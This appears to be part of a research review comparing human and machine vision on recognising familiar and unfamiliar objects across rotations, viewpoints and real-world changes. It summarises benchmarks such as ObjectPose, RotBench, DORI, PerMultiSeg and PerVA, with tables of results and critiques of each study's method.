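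Averaging over groups makes these correlations look stronger because it removes most of the variation between individual trials. With VGGT's confidence controlled for, the correlation between solution layer and response time was reliable but weak, at 0.16.

VGGT and people can find the same trials difficult even if they solve them in different ways. Two very similar pots seen from opposite sides, for example, would challenge almost any observer. Bonnen and colleagues note that people solve these trials by moving their eyes from one part of an image to another, while VGGT processes everything in a single pass.

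### How much VGGT's score says about one-shot recognition

VGGT's result is strong evidence that an image model can match unfamiliar objects across viewpoints as well as people can. It also weakens the case that such matching requires Biederman's geons or any other built-in description of solid parts. The evidence for one-shot recognition is weaker, because the observer in the pot trial has to remember the first photograph after it disappears.

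In the odd-one-out task, all three images stay on the screen, so a person can look back and forth to compare one handle or corner at a time. VGGT also receives both images in a pair at once. The published averages combine this task with the match-to-sample version, so they do not show how much worse people or VGGT would do if the first image disappeared.

Unlike a person, a computer can keep an exact copy of the reference image and give it to VGGT again with each test image, so a delay need not reduce the model's accuracy. But VGGT would then have to process the stored image again with every candidate, which becomes slow when there are many known objects. An ordinary encoder can store one embedding per object and compare it quickly with many others.

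VGGT's readout also suited the task, because its training taught it to match points on the same object across views. DINOv2's readout only compared whole-image embeddings. In the 2024 study, DINOv2-Large scored 40% with a trained classifier, compared with 28.5% without one, although the sets of conditions differed. The readout can therefore explain some of DINOv2's disadvantage, but even 40% was only about half the human score.

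The 2026 average covers 21 conditions, while the original benchmark has 25. Four of the original conditions used random backgrounds, and the conditions named in the later paper do not include the animals and faces on such backgrounds. Leaving them out probably helped VGGT, because when two pictures of one aeroplane have unrelated backgrounds, most points in one picture have no match in the other. Lee and DiCarlo's participants coped almost perfectly with new backgrounds after one example, so changing the background would be a useful test for VGGT.

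Bonnen and colleagues tested four models trained on several views, and only VGGT reached human-level accuracy. The four differ in design, training data and size, so it is unclear why VGGT succeeded.

### Newer encoders and vision-language models

A limited search found no study that gave both people and a 2026 encoder or vision-language model one view of an unfamiliar object, then measured how well they recognized it under controlled transformations. Several recent studies cover parts of this comparison.

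*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven encoders, including DINOv3, on photographs of objects such as stoves, sofas and toy cats. Each encoder received labelled pictures from some angles and had to mark the pixels belonging to each category in pictures from other angles. The score was the overlap between the marked area and the true area, divided by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scored 1.

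DINOv3 scored 0.809 with labelled pictures from four angles, and 0.773 with labelled pictures from only one angle and test pictures turned by up to 90 degrees. Between the same two conditions, DINOv2 fell from 0.763 to 0.728, and another encoder, TIPS, fell from 0.667 to 0.462. For all seven encoders, most of the drop came with the first small turns.

DINOv2 lost little here, even though it did badly on MOCHI's similar objects. The two results are compatible because an encoder can recognise that something is a stove from any side without being able to tell one stove from another. Lilova and colleagues used familiar categories and did not test people, so their results do not show whether DINOv3 has closed the gap on unfamiliar objects.

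Vision-language models have had difficulty recognising scenes from new viewpoints. In *4MT-VLM*, when only the position of the sun had changed, Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognised 30% of scenes with one landmark and all scenes with six. When the viewpoint moved by 45 degrees or more, its accuracy rose only from 12% with one landmark to 19% with six, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

Pooled accuracy in that test was lowest at 135 degrees and recovered to 23% at 180 degrees. Some encoders in the 2024 MOCHI study also did better when an object had turned almost completely around than at intermediate angles. A half-turn about a vertical axis leaves an object's outline much the same except that left and right are swapped, which may make the object easier to recognize. A test that used only the largest turn could therefore miss the angles at which a model does worst.

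*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between people and vision-language models on unfamiliar objects. The researchers used image generators to create 90 objects and animals. Thirty were familiar, 30 combined familiar things (such as a boar and a toaster), and 30 were entirely new. Each had an invented name. The researchers then altered each picture step by step, for example by removing parts or deforming the shape.

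Thirty people and five models compared an original object with an altered version and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same name. People and models largely agreed on which changes mattered most. Adding or removing parts lowered the ratings most, followed by deforming the shape. But people were much stricter. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, their average rating was below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6.

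These ratings have no right answers, because whether a pot without its handles deserves the same name depends on how people use words. A person who says no may still recognise the pot. People also saw the pictures side by side, so they didn't have to remember anything. When the researchers checked 100 of the larger alterations made by the image generators, they found that 18% were faulty or undesirable.

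The five models, which included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were either small or from 2025 or earlier. None was close to the strongest available in late 2026, so current models may not be as lenient.

Part of that leniency came from a tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues gave one of the models, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of completely different objects and asked the same question, it answered 6, meaning "agree", for 30% of them. A model like this would appear very tolerant of transformations if it only had to judge whether two pictures showed the same thing. Making it choose between the right pot and a distractor would remove that advantage.

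## Models tested on familiar kinds of object in unusual orientations and sizes

A model can fail the pot trial because it learned too little from one photograph of the pot, or because it could not recognize the pot in a new orientation. Tests with familiar kinds of object leave out the learning step. The model has already learned to recognize teapots from many photographs, and the experimenter shows it a teapot lying on its side or seen from below. Only the view is new, so the test measures robustness alone.

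A high score on such a test may reflect example-based invariance, so it is weak evidence that the model would recognise an unfamiliar object when rotated. Failure is somewhat more informative. If a model has trained on thousands of photographs of teapots and still cannot recognise one on its side, there is reason to doubt that it would do better with an unfamiliar object it has seen only once.

### Which changes are hardest

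Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016), in *Humans and deep networks largely agree*, ranked four transformations by difficulty. They rendered cars, ships, motorcycles and animals from about 16 3D computer models of each. At the strongest of four levels, an object's size and position varied by up to 60%, and its orientation by up to 90 degrees both in the picture plane and in depth. In the main experiments, people saw each picture for 25 milliseconds, then a blank screen and a noise pattern. They pressed one of four keys to identify the category.

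The researchers compared pictures in which all four transformations varied with pictures in which one stayed constant, to measure how much each contributed to the errors. On natural backgrounds at the strongest level, people's accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher when the objects were not rotated in depth. Keeping the position constant hardly helped. Rotation in depth was therefore the hardest change, followed by size, in-plane rotation and position.

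The same changes were difficult for AlexNet and a 19-layer network, and both scored higher than people. The comparison favoured the networks, because each had a classifier trained on 300 labelled pictures per category from the same collection, while people saw each picture for 25 milliseconds.

The ranking applies only to the ranges tested, but it broadly agrees with Lee and DiCarlo's results on unfamiliar objects. People therefore seem to find much the same changes difficult whether or not the object is familiar.

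### Benchmarks of strange poses

In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues tested two standard networks, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, on computer-rendered objects in unusual poses. *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2023) reports that the networks misclassified most of the poses. ObjectNet, also published in 2019, uses photographs of real objects and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Its photographs vary in rotation, viewpoint and background together, so a drop in accuracy on ObjectNet can't be attributed to rotation alone.

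Abbas and Deny isolated the effect of rotation with ObjectPose, a set of 27,540 rendered images of 17 objects. They picked objects that ResNet-50 classified correctly more than 90% of the time within 10 degrees of upright, then tested 38 networks on the same objects at other angles. Accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, and by 29.5 points on average.

Networks trained on more images generally had smaller gaps. The best was a large version of Noisy Student EfficientNet, trained on 300 million images. Its training included artificially rotated images, and it did very well when the whole image was rotated. It did less well when only the object was rotated, especially in depth, which rotating an image can't imitate. The networks did worst when an object was rotated 90 degrees in depth.

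The weaker networks seem to have relied partly on the background, because they did better when it stayed upright while the object rotated within the image. The best networks did better when the background rotated with the object, and their accuracy on ObjectPose rose when the researchers removed the natural backgrounds.

Abbas and Deny also combined rotation about all three axes with changes of size. The loss grew to between 24.5 and 78.2 points, and even the best network got only 75% right. For most networks, a simple rule predicted the result:

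P(correct when resized and turned) = P(correct when resized) × P(correct when turned)

A network that recognises 90% of resized objects and 80% of turned ones should therefore recognise 72% (0.9 × 0.8) of objects that are both resized and turned. If the rule held for more changes, a network that recognised 90% of objects after any one of five changes would recognise only 59% after all five. This matters for everyday recognition because an object seen again after some time has usually changed in several ways at once.

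Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on frames from videos that people made by walking around common objects, which show milder changes of viewpoint than ObjectPose. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower on these frames than on ordinary photographs of the same ten categories, and four networks with very large training sets did nearly as well on the frames as on the photographs. The drop was much smaller than on ObjectPose, possibly because a person walking around a chair never sees it upside down.

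### Tolerance that does not carry over

To handle changes in a new object's appearance, a model has to apply what it learned from changes in other objects. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2023), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, tested whether models can do this. They built more than 7 million images with controlled changes in pose, position, background, lighting colour and size.

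The best models of the time were not robust to common changes in pose, size or background. Varying these conditions during training helped only when it was done for a large share of the training objects. When only some classes were varied, the models became more robust on other classes only if those closely resembled the varied ones.

This fits Leibo and colleagues' account of rotation in depth and suggests that the transfer Miller and colleagues found between handwritten characters may not extend to solid objects. A model's ability to recognize an unfamiliar pot after rotation may depend on how many pot-like objects it has been shown rotating.

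### The same rotated objects for people and models

Abbas and Deny looked at the networks' errors and judged that a person would not have made them, but they did not test people. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) tested people on 51 kinds of object, such as a pitcher, a lawn mower and a folding chair.

The researchers rendered a solid model of each object upright and in 180 random orientations, without a background. They then ran the pictures through Noisy Student EfficientNet, the best network on ObjectPose. The final set of 147 images had 51 upright objects, 51 rotated objects that EfficientNet classified correctly and 45 rotated objects that it misclassified. The last group was smaller because EfficientNet recognised six of the objects in every orientation.

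In each trial, the observer chose between two names for the object, one right and one wrong. If EfficientNet had misclassified the picture, the wrong name was its answer. Otherwise, the wrong name was its second-best guess, or occasionally a lower one when the second was too close in meaning to the right name.

Twenty-four people took part, and each saw a given object in only one pose. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. Flickering coloured checks then appeared for half a second, followed by the two names. The participants also did the task with no time limit, taking about two seconds per picture on average.

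The models were five classifiers trained only on images and seven vision-language models, including SigLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture. A classifier's answer was whichever of the two names had the higher output. Most of the vision-language models received the picture with a written question and the two options. The table gives the results, with the last column corrected for chance.

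| Observer | Upright | Rotated | Robustness gap (points) | Rotated, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% | −0.9 | 0.98 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% | 9.6 | 0.77 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% | 20.4 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% | 1.4 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% | 15.2 | 0.70 |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% | 14.0 | 0.68 |
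| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% | 20.3 | 0.59 |
| SWAG, best vision-only network | 100% | 70.1% | 29.9 | 0.40 |
| Average of five vision-only networks | 99.6% | 67.1% | 32.5 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% | 31.6 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% | 46.4 | −0.08 |

Given enough time, people lost no accuracy when the objects were rotated, but the vision-only networks lost about a third of theirs. The artificial look of the pictures does not explain this drop, because the five networks scored between 91.1% and 100% on objects tilted by no more than 10 degrees.

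Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well as people. Their scores differed by 1.2 percentage points, which means little because each of the 96 rotated pictures was worth about one point. The researchers also left out a few pictures for which Gemini returned a safety error instead of an answer.

It is unclear why Gemini did so well. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that vision-language models may benefit from considering both names while processing the picture, but this would also apply to GPT-4o and Claude. Gemini may also have learned from more images, or from more images of rotated objects. The 3D models of the objects were available online, so Gemini may have trained on pictures of them.

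Claude 3 Opus scored below 50%, but this is weak evidence that the pictures systematically misled it. A model that guessed on 96 pictures would often score that low, and the researchers counted any reply other than the two names as wrong. All of these vision-language models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

### What people gain from a longer look

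When people saw the rotated objects for 40 milliseconds, they did about as well as SWAG. At 150 milliseconds they did better than every vision-only network, though worse than with no time limit. The flickering checks interrupt the processing that would otherwise continue after the picture disappears.

Reducing the viewing time to 40 milliseconds lowered people's accuracy by only about 8 points for upright objects, compared with 29 points for rotated ones. Poor visibility therefore cannot explain most of the loss for rotated objects. Recognising an object in an unusual pose seems to require processing that recognising an upright one does not.

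Ollikka and colleagues discuss several kinds of processing that could take this time. The brain may need longer to gather enough detail from the picture. After roughly the first 80 milliseconds, later visual areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and the checkered mask may disrupt this exchange. Eye movements could help too, but they begin too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A vision-only network does the same amount of computation for every picture, so the outcome of a comparison with people depends on how long they are allowed to look.

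In Kheradpisheh and colleagues' experiments, shortening the flash from 25 to 12.5 milliseconds made little difference. Their participants chose among four very different categories, whereas Ollikka and colleagues offered wrong names that a strong network had rated as plausible. A brief look may be enough to tell a car from an animal at most angles, but not to distinguish objects that are easier to confuse, such as a jellyfish and a lampshade.

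### Comparing mistakes

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on entirely different pictures. Error consistency measures whether they tend to fail on the same ones. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, applied to whether each answer was right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For two observers who are each right 70% of the time, that is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. If they agree on 79% of the pictures, κ is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would if their errors were unrelated.

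Ollikka and colleagues calculated κ for the five vision-only networks and the people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds. No single person saw every rotated picture, so the researchers combined the answers of three people at a time. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's errors.

The examples suggest that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details, as Ollikka and colleagues propose. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while three of the four groups of people got it right. The networks recognised jellyfish that most people mistook for lampshades, which have a similar outline. This explanation is plausible but rests on a few pictures. A proper test would vary the objects' surface texture separately from their shape, as the researchers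 acknowledge.

The low consistency between people and networks may also have a simpler cause. Errors varied more between people than between networks, and some answers after a 40-millisecond flash must have been guesses. A guess agrees with another answer only by chance, so guessing pulls κ towards zero even if people and networks find the same pictures hard. It would be more informative to compare how well networks agree with people to how well people agree with each other.

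### Pictures that had already fooled a network

Nearly half of the rotated pictures were in the test because EfficientNet had misclassified them, which could make the test unfair to other networks. Ollikka and colleagues therefore left EfficientNet out of the comparison and reported the two sets of rotated pictures separately.

On the pictures that EfficientNet got right, people were nearly 100% accurate, while the five vision-only networks averaged 80.0% and SWAG scored 82%. On the pictures that EfficientNet got wrong, the networks averaged 54.2%, close to guessing, but people did not do significantly worse than on the pictures it got right. EfficientNet failed on about 14.5% of random poses, so the researchers did not search for especially strange ones.

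This reply is convincing on the main point. Pictures that one network classified correctly should, if anything, be easier for other networks, yet people still did much better on them. But the selection exaggerated the gap. If EfficientNet had failed on 14.5% of the rotated pictures, as in a random sample, the networks would have averaged about 76%, and their robustness gap would have been about 23 points instead of 32.5.

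The reply doesn't address the wrong names, which came from EfficientNet's guesses in both sets. When one network guesses a wrong name, other networks are probably more likely than people to choose it too. Including some mistakes that people made under time pressure among the wrong names would have balanced this.

Most of the vision-language models also did worse on the pictures that EfficientNet had misclassified. GPT-4o lost 18 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 32, but Gemini 1.5 Flash lost only 4.7.

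### Robustness after a few labelled examples

The models described so far learned their categories from large collections of pictures. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) used only one, five or about 13 labelled photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They kept each pre-trained network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings. They then tested the classifier on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on five collections that differ from ImageNet, including sketches, paintings and ObjectNet.

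The table averages the results over the three amounts of training data. MSN and DINO learned from ImageNet pictures without labels. CLIP learned from captioned pictures and can also classify pictures from class names alone.

| Model and what it learned the classes from | Ordinary photographs | Altered collections | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, class names only | 67.9% | 57.4% | 10.6 |
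| CLIP, a few examples | 50.8% | 27.5% | 23.3 |
| DINO, a few examples | 56.7% | 22.0% | 34.7 |
| MSN, a few examples | 61.4% | 22.8% | 38.6 |

CLIP did better when given class names and no examples than when given a few examples and no names, and the gap was larger on the altered collections. A few photographs may happen to share a background or a viewpoint, and the classifier has no way to separate these irrelevant features from the relevant ones. A name lets CLIP use everything it learned from captions containing that name.

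The altered collections show different objects and some cover fewer classes, so the differences in the table are not strictly robustness gaps. One collection contains only pictures that ResNet-50 had misclassified. The table also averages ObjectNet's result with the others, so it does not show how much of the loss came from unusual viewpoints.

CLIP did poorly when given only class names for images unlike those it was trained on. On photographs of 182 animal species taken by camera traps in new locations, it scored 16.8% this way, while DINO averaged 19.8% after training on small sets of labelled images. On microscope images of tissue that might contain a tumour, CLIP scored 51.6% with names alone, compared with 50% for guessing.

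This is a disadvantage for one-shot recognition of an individual object. An unfamiliar pot has no name to distinguish it in a caption, so a model has to learn it from the picture, which was the less robust way to learn on ImageNet.

Singh and colleagues also tested methods that other researchers had designed to make networks more robust. They counted a method as an improvement only if it passed two tests:

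- Accuracy on the altered pictures had to be higher than that of the reference model without the method.
- Accuracy on the altered pictures also had to be higher than expected from accuracy on the ordinary ones, judging by a curve fitted to standard models.

The second condition alone would not be enough, because a method could meet it while reducing accuracy on both kinds of picture.

Most of the methods helped on ImageNet but not consistently on the animal and tissue pictures. Only WiSE-FT applied to CLIP brought significant improvements on all three datasets, both with full training data and with most of the reduced amounts. WiSE-FT averages a network's weights from before and after training on the new examples, which presumably preserves some of what the network learned earlier. Methods that make a model robust when labelled data is plentiful therefore can't be relied on when there are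 only a few examples.

### Naming an orientation is a different task

Several recent benchmarks test whether vision-language models can tell which way an object or picture is turned. Their results are not reliable evidence about recognition in unusual poses, because a model could have either ability without the other. A model that used only Anselmi and colleagues' signature could recognise a pot at any tilt but could never report the tilt. Another model could tell from the position of the sky that a photograph is upside down, without recognising anything else in it.

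In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed models photographs turned anticlockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked them to choose the angle. All the models they describe in detail did well on upright pictures, and several recognised most upside-down ones. None could reliably tell a 90-degree turn from a 270-degree turn. GPT-4o, for example, was right on 69% of pictures turned 90 degrees but only 19% of those turned 270 degrees.

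The three people who judged the same kind of picture averaged above 97% accuracy. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers discarded pictures that at least two of the three got wrong, but this seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one on quarter-turns.

GPT-4o also scored 84.8% on Ollikka and colleagues' rotated objects. The pictures differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the result fits the idea that a model can often recognise a rotated object without being able to identify its rotation.

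*Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of questions with DORI, a benchmark of 33,656 multiple-choice questions about 67 categories of object. They include coarse questions, such as whether a car faces the camera, and precise ones, such as how many degrees an object has turned between two pictures. The best of 24 models scored 54.2% on the coarse questions and 45.0% on the precise ones.

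Fourteen experts answered a sample of the questions and scored about 20 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro. That model was already old by 2026, and the sampled questions had only three options, so this comparison is weak evidence of how far current models are from people.

Training can remove much of the difficulty. A small Qwen model's accuracy on held-out DORI examples rose by 37 to 43 points after it was trained on about 27,000 others. Both sets of examples came from the same sources, which probably made this gain larger. The model also improved on three other tests of spatial reasoning.

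### Where the orientation gets lost

These failures may occur because the model's image encoder discards the orientation before the language part can use it. If so, the embeddings would be nearly invariant to orientation, which would help recognition. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) tested this explanation on four open models in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*.

The researchers rotated pictures in steps of one degree and recorded the encoder's output for each. A linear formula fitted to 80% of the rotated versions predicted the angle of the rest with an average error below 3 degrees. The complete models failed when asked for the angle. The encoders therefore capture information about orientation that the later stages don't use.

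The test was easy for the encoders. The formula was fitted to the same picture at neighbouring angles, so it only had to interpolate between them, and the embeddings contained hundreds of thousands of numbers or more. The result shows that an embedding changes in an orderly way as a picture turns, but not that the same formula would work on pictures it wasn't fitted to.

Even so, the embeddings were clearly not invariant to rotation. As Sorscher and colleagues' theory implies, a learner can still recognise the object if turning it doesn't move its embedding towards the distractor's. An encoder's embeddings can therefore reflect the object's angle and still support recognition, so a test of one ability doesn't predict the result of a test of the other.

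### Current frontier models

Newer models seem much better at some orientation questions. *RotBench* and DORI cover few models from 2026, but *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system for planning camera positions, includes a small test of GPT-5.4. The model had to identify the front and top of ten household appliances and 58 of their parts from six views of each whole appliance and twelve of each part. It got both directions right in 92.65% of the 68 cases, compared with 55.88% for GPT-4o.

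That is a large improvement, but the task depends partly on knowing what appliances look like. A model that recognises a control panel can infer which side is the front without measuring any angle. The test also included no people and no unusual poses.

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other frontier models on 55 benchmarks. Astra scored highest in each of the areas below, for which the researchers also had human results.

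| Area | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| Reasoning about solid objects and several views | 89.6% | 94.1% |
| Telling apart very similar things | 86.1% | 96.5% |
| Visual recognition | 77.0% | 98.9% |

The largest difference in the table is 22 points, in recognition. Rasheed and colleagues preferred benchmarks that were still difficult for frontier models, so this gap doesn't measure how often Astra misidentifies ordinary photographs. The scores also don't separate unusual poses from other causes of difficulty.

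Published scores for 2026 frontier models on recognising familiar objects in unusual poses are hard to find. Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people in Ollikka and colleagues' test, so current models could plausibly do at least as well. They could be tested on the same 147 pictures, but those are public, and a model may have trained on them. New renderings of objects whose 3D models have never been online would give a more reliable result.

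## Real photographs of one object, animal or face, across settings, ageing and wear

Rendered objects, like those in Ollikka and colleagues' test, let experimenters change one thing at a time. In photographs of the same mug, dog or face, the viewpoint, lighting, camera and background usually change together, and over months or years the subject changes too. These photographs are closer to everyday recognition, but they make it harder to tell why an observer failed.

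### Finding one mug among several

*Where is My Mug?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called PerMultiSeg. A model gets a reference image of one object, with the background removed, and has to mark that object's pixels in a test image. The 1,079 test images cover 45 categories, mostly manufactured goods such as mugs, bottles and shoes. A test image contains 3.67 objects of the same category on average.

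The distractors are the same product and colour as the right object, so only details such as a scuff, a label or what is in the mug distinguish them from it.

The score is the area shared by the marked region and the object, divided by the total area the two cover together. Lilova and colleagues used the same overlap measure.

If a mug covers 1,000 pixels and a model marks 1,000 pixels, 800 of them on the mug, the two areas together cover 1,200 pixels and the overlap is 800/1,200, or 67%. A model that marks only the wrong mug scores 0. The table gives the mean overlap on PerMultiSeg and, where available, on PerSeg, an older benchmark with one such object in each test image.

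| Method | Designed to find | PerSeg | PerMultiSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher | A category, from one example | – | 23.2% |
| SegGPT | A category, from one example | – | 29.3% |
| DCAMA | A category, from one example | – | 32.2% |
| GF-SAM | A category, from one example | – | 38.0% |
| PerSAM | One particular object | 89.3% | 21.7% |
| PDM | One particular object | 95.4% | 23.7% |
| P²SAM | One particular object | 95.7% | 31.6% |
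| The new method | One particular object | 95.8% | 80.1% |

A method built for categories is supposed to mark every mug in a picture. If there are 3.67 mugs of equal size, marking them all gives an overlap of 1/3.67, or 27%, with the target mug. Picking one at random and outlining it perfectly gives about the same on average. The category methods' scores of 23 to 38% are therefore close to what a method would get if it could not recognise the particular mug.

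The three older methods for finding particular objects did no better. They scored highly on PerSeg, where a method only has to find the one mug in the picture and doesn't have to tell it apart from other mugs.

The new method works in three steps:

1. An object detector draws a box around everything that might be an object.
2. A matcher compares the contents of each box with the reference image and picks the closest.
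3. SAM, a model that outlines whatever is at a given place in a picture, traces the object in that box.

In 8.4% of test pairs, no box covered the right object, and the later steps could not correct this. In another 12.8%, a suitable box existed but the matcher picked a different one. When a suitable box existed, the matcher chose it 86% of the time. Corrected for chance, this is 0.81 if the matcher was effectively choosing among 3.67 similar objects.

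A control experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that poor matching weakens earlier methods at least as much as missed objects, which they describe as the main weakness. P²SAM's overlap fell from 31.6% to 22.1% when they gave it the boxes from the new method. P²SAM summarised each object in one averaged embedding, which could not separate the look-alikes even when the right box was available.

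### Comparing patches instead of whole pictures

The new matcher divides each image into 256 patches and gives each patch its own embedding. It pairs the patches of the reference image with those of the candidate to minimize the total difference. Then it discards the two thirds of the pairs that match worst and adds up the differences for the rest. The final score gives this sum a weight of 0.75 and a comparison of whole-image embeddings a weight of 0.25.

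Discarding the worst-matching patches helps when something stands in front of the mug or the background intrudes. In principle, it may also discard the evidence that two mugs are different. If they differ only in a chip on the rim, the chip is likely to be in one of those patches.

The next table compares encoders on the 135 pairs that the researchers used for tuning.

| Encoder | One embedding per picture | Patch matching |
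|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 83.9% | 88.0% |
| SigLIP-2 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| CLIP | 71.4% | 74.8% |
| DINOv2 | 67.0% | 80.7% |
| DINOv3 | 65.2% | 78.3% |

A different choice on one pair moves these scores by about 0.7 points, so three or four pairs could account for the difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3. The researchers also used these same pairs to pick the best share of patches for each encoder, which slightly inflates the scores in the right-hand column. DINOv2's gain of almost 14 points is too large for either effect to explain easily. The gain supports the suspicion that DINOv2 did poorly in Bonnen and colleagues' 2026 test partly because the test compared whole-image embeddings.

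On this small sample, DINOv3 is no better than DINOv2 at telling similar objects apart, a question Lilova and colleagues' results had left open.

Some of the distractors may be less alike than the selection rule implies. BLIP-2 reached 83.9% with a single embedding per picture, although the rule was meant to make such comparisons fail. On the full test, SAM3, a successor to SAM, scored 70.1% when given a written caption of the object. Two clean mugs of the same model would get the same caption, so the score means that many pairs probably differed in something a caption can describe, such as a mug's contents or a visible scuff.

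The overlap was 70.7% when objects in the scene were partly covered and 81.5% when none were. In one failure that Nguyen and colleagues show, the right object's label faces away from the camera while a similar label is visible on a distractor. No method that relies on appearance could be expected to get this right, because the right object's label is out of view.

The benchmark has no human scores, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 20 points a careful person could recover and how many are lost because the photographs lack the necessary information. The right object is also always present, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can detect that the mug is absent.

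### When the object may be missing

Nakamura and Hong (2026), in *Personalized Object Identification and Localization via In-Context Inference with Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a model can distinguish a reference object from another object of the same class. Their method, IPLoc-ID, trains a vision-language model to draw a box around the most likely candidate, then generate and answer a yes-or-no question about whether all the boxes contain the same object. The training set has 700 test images that contain the reference object and 700 that contain a different object of the same class.

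They score the yes-or-no answers with F1:

F1 = 2 × correct yes answers / (2 × correct yes answers + wrong yes answers + wrong no answers)

The table gives F1 with one reference image. With 100 images that contain the object and 100 that do not, a model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 200/(200 + 100 + 0), or 0.667. VFM is a detector built to find categories from a few examples.

| Model | LaSOT, distractor of the same class | VastTrack, distractor of the same class | GOT-10K, distractor of another class |
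|---|---|---|---|
| VFM | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.942 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B with written instructions | 0.866 | 0.802 | 0.951 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B trained with IPLoc-ID | 0.956 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

VFM did well when the distractor was a different kind of thing, but only about as well as always answering "yes" when it was the same kind. A test that uses only distractors of a different kind can therefore make a model that detects categories appear to recognise individuals.

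On VastTrack, the trained model's F1 rose from 0.930 with one reference image to 0.982 with eight, while the untrained model's fell from 0.802 to 0.726. Both figures for this largest model come from a single run.

The trained model's F1 is weaker evidence of object recognition than it looks, because Nakamura and Hong took the reference images and the matching test image from one video and the non-matching test image from another. A model could therefore answer correctly by matching the road or room instead of the object. On VastTrack with one reference image, the model's F1 was 0.93, but the mean overlap between its boxes and the right object was only 0.43. This gives some reason to suspect that the model used the background, though poor overlap can also come from badly drawn boxes around the right object.

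A better set of negative images would expose models that recognise the background instead of the object. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2025), in *Personalization Toolkit*, made such a set for the This-Is-My-Img benchmark, which supplies five reference frames per object. Some of the negatives are frames from the same video as the object, taken when it is out of sight, so a model that relies on the background would wrongly accept them. Others show different people's belongings, and a third group consists of generated look-alikes with the distinctive details changed. These look-alikes are a less certain test than the frames from the same video, because a model might reject them for looking artificial.

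### One object out of 329

In these tests the model compares one known object with a few candidates, but an assistant that knew everything in a person's home would have to identify one object among hundreds. *Training-Free Personalization via Retrieval and Reasoning on Fingerprints* (Das, Talon and colleagues, 2025) introduces PerVA to test this, with 329 objects in 21 categories and one reference image of each object. The categories range in size from two pairs of headphones to 70 retail products.

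R2P has a vision-language model list the details that distinguish each object from others of its kind, such as the logo on a shirt. Given a test image, it finds the three known objects with the most similar embeddings and reasons about which object's details fit best. It then checks the answer against the details by separately comparing image and text embeddings. If this check gives a different result, the model compares the test image with each of the three reference images in turn.

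In a version of R2P without the final comparisons, writing down the details raised the share of captions that named the right object from 62.8% to 71.2%. Morgenstern and colleagues inferred that people given one example of a category pick out what is unusual about it. R2P is instructed to do something similar, but that is not evidence that people work this way.

R2P's accuracy depends on the task. When the task was to decide whether a particular object was in a picture, R2P was right for 90.2% of pictures that contained the object and 92.8% of pictures that did not. When the task was to describe the picture, it named the right object 72.5% of the time. The second task is harder because small error rates add up across many objects. If R2P wrongly accepted 7.2% of the other 328 objects, it would accept about 24 wrong objects for every photograph.

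On the second task, two earlier methods, MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA, named the right object in only 0.3% and 6.6% of captions. They had scored 84.7% and 81.6% on the smaller benchmarks made for them, which have 29 and 40 mostly distinctive objects. Both methods were designed to train on several photographs of each object, so having a single reference image put them at a disadvantage unrelated to the distractors.

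Image encoders can do the search without a language model. With DINOv2 embeddings, the nearest match was the right object 68.5% of the time, and the right object was among the ten nearest matches 96.4% of the time. With CLIP's image embeddings, the nearest match was the right object only 54.0% of the time.

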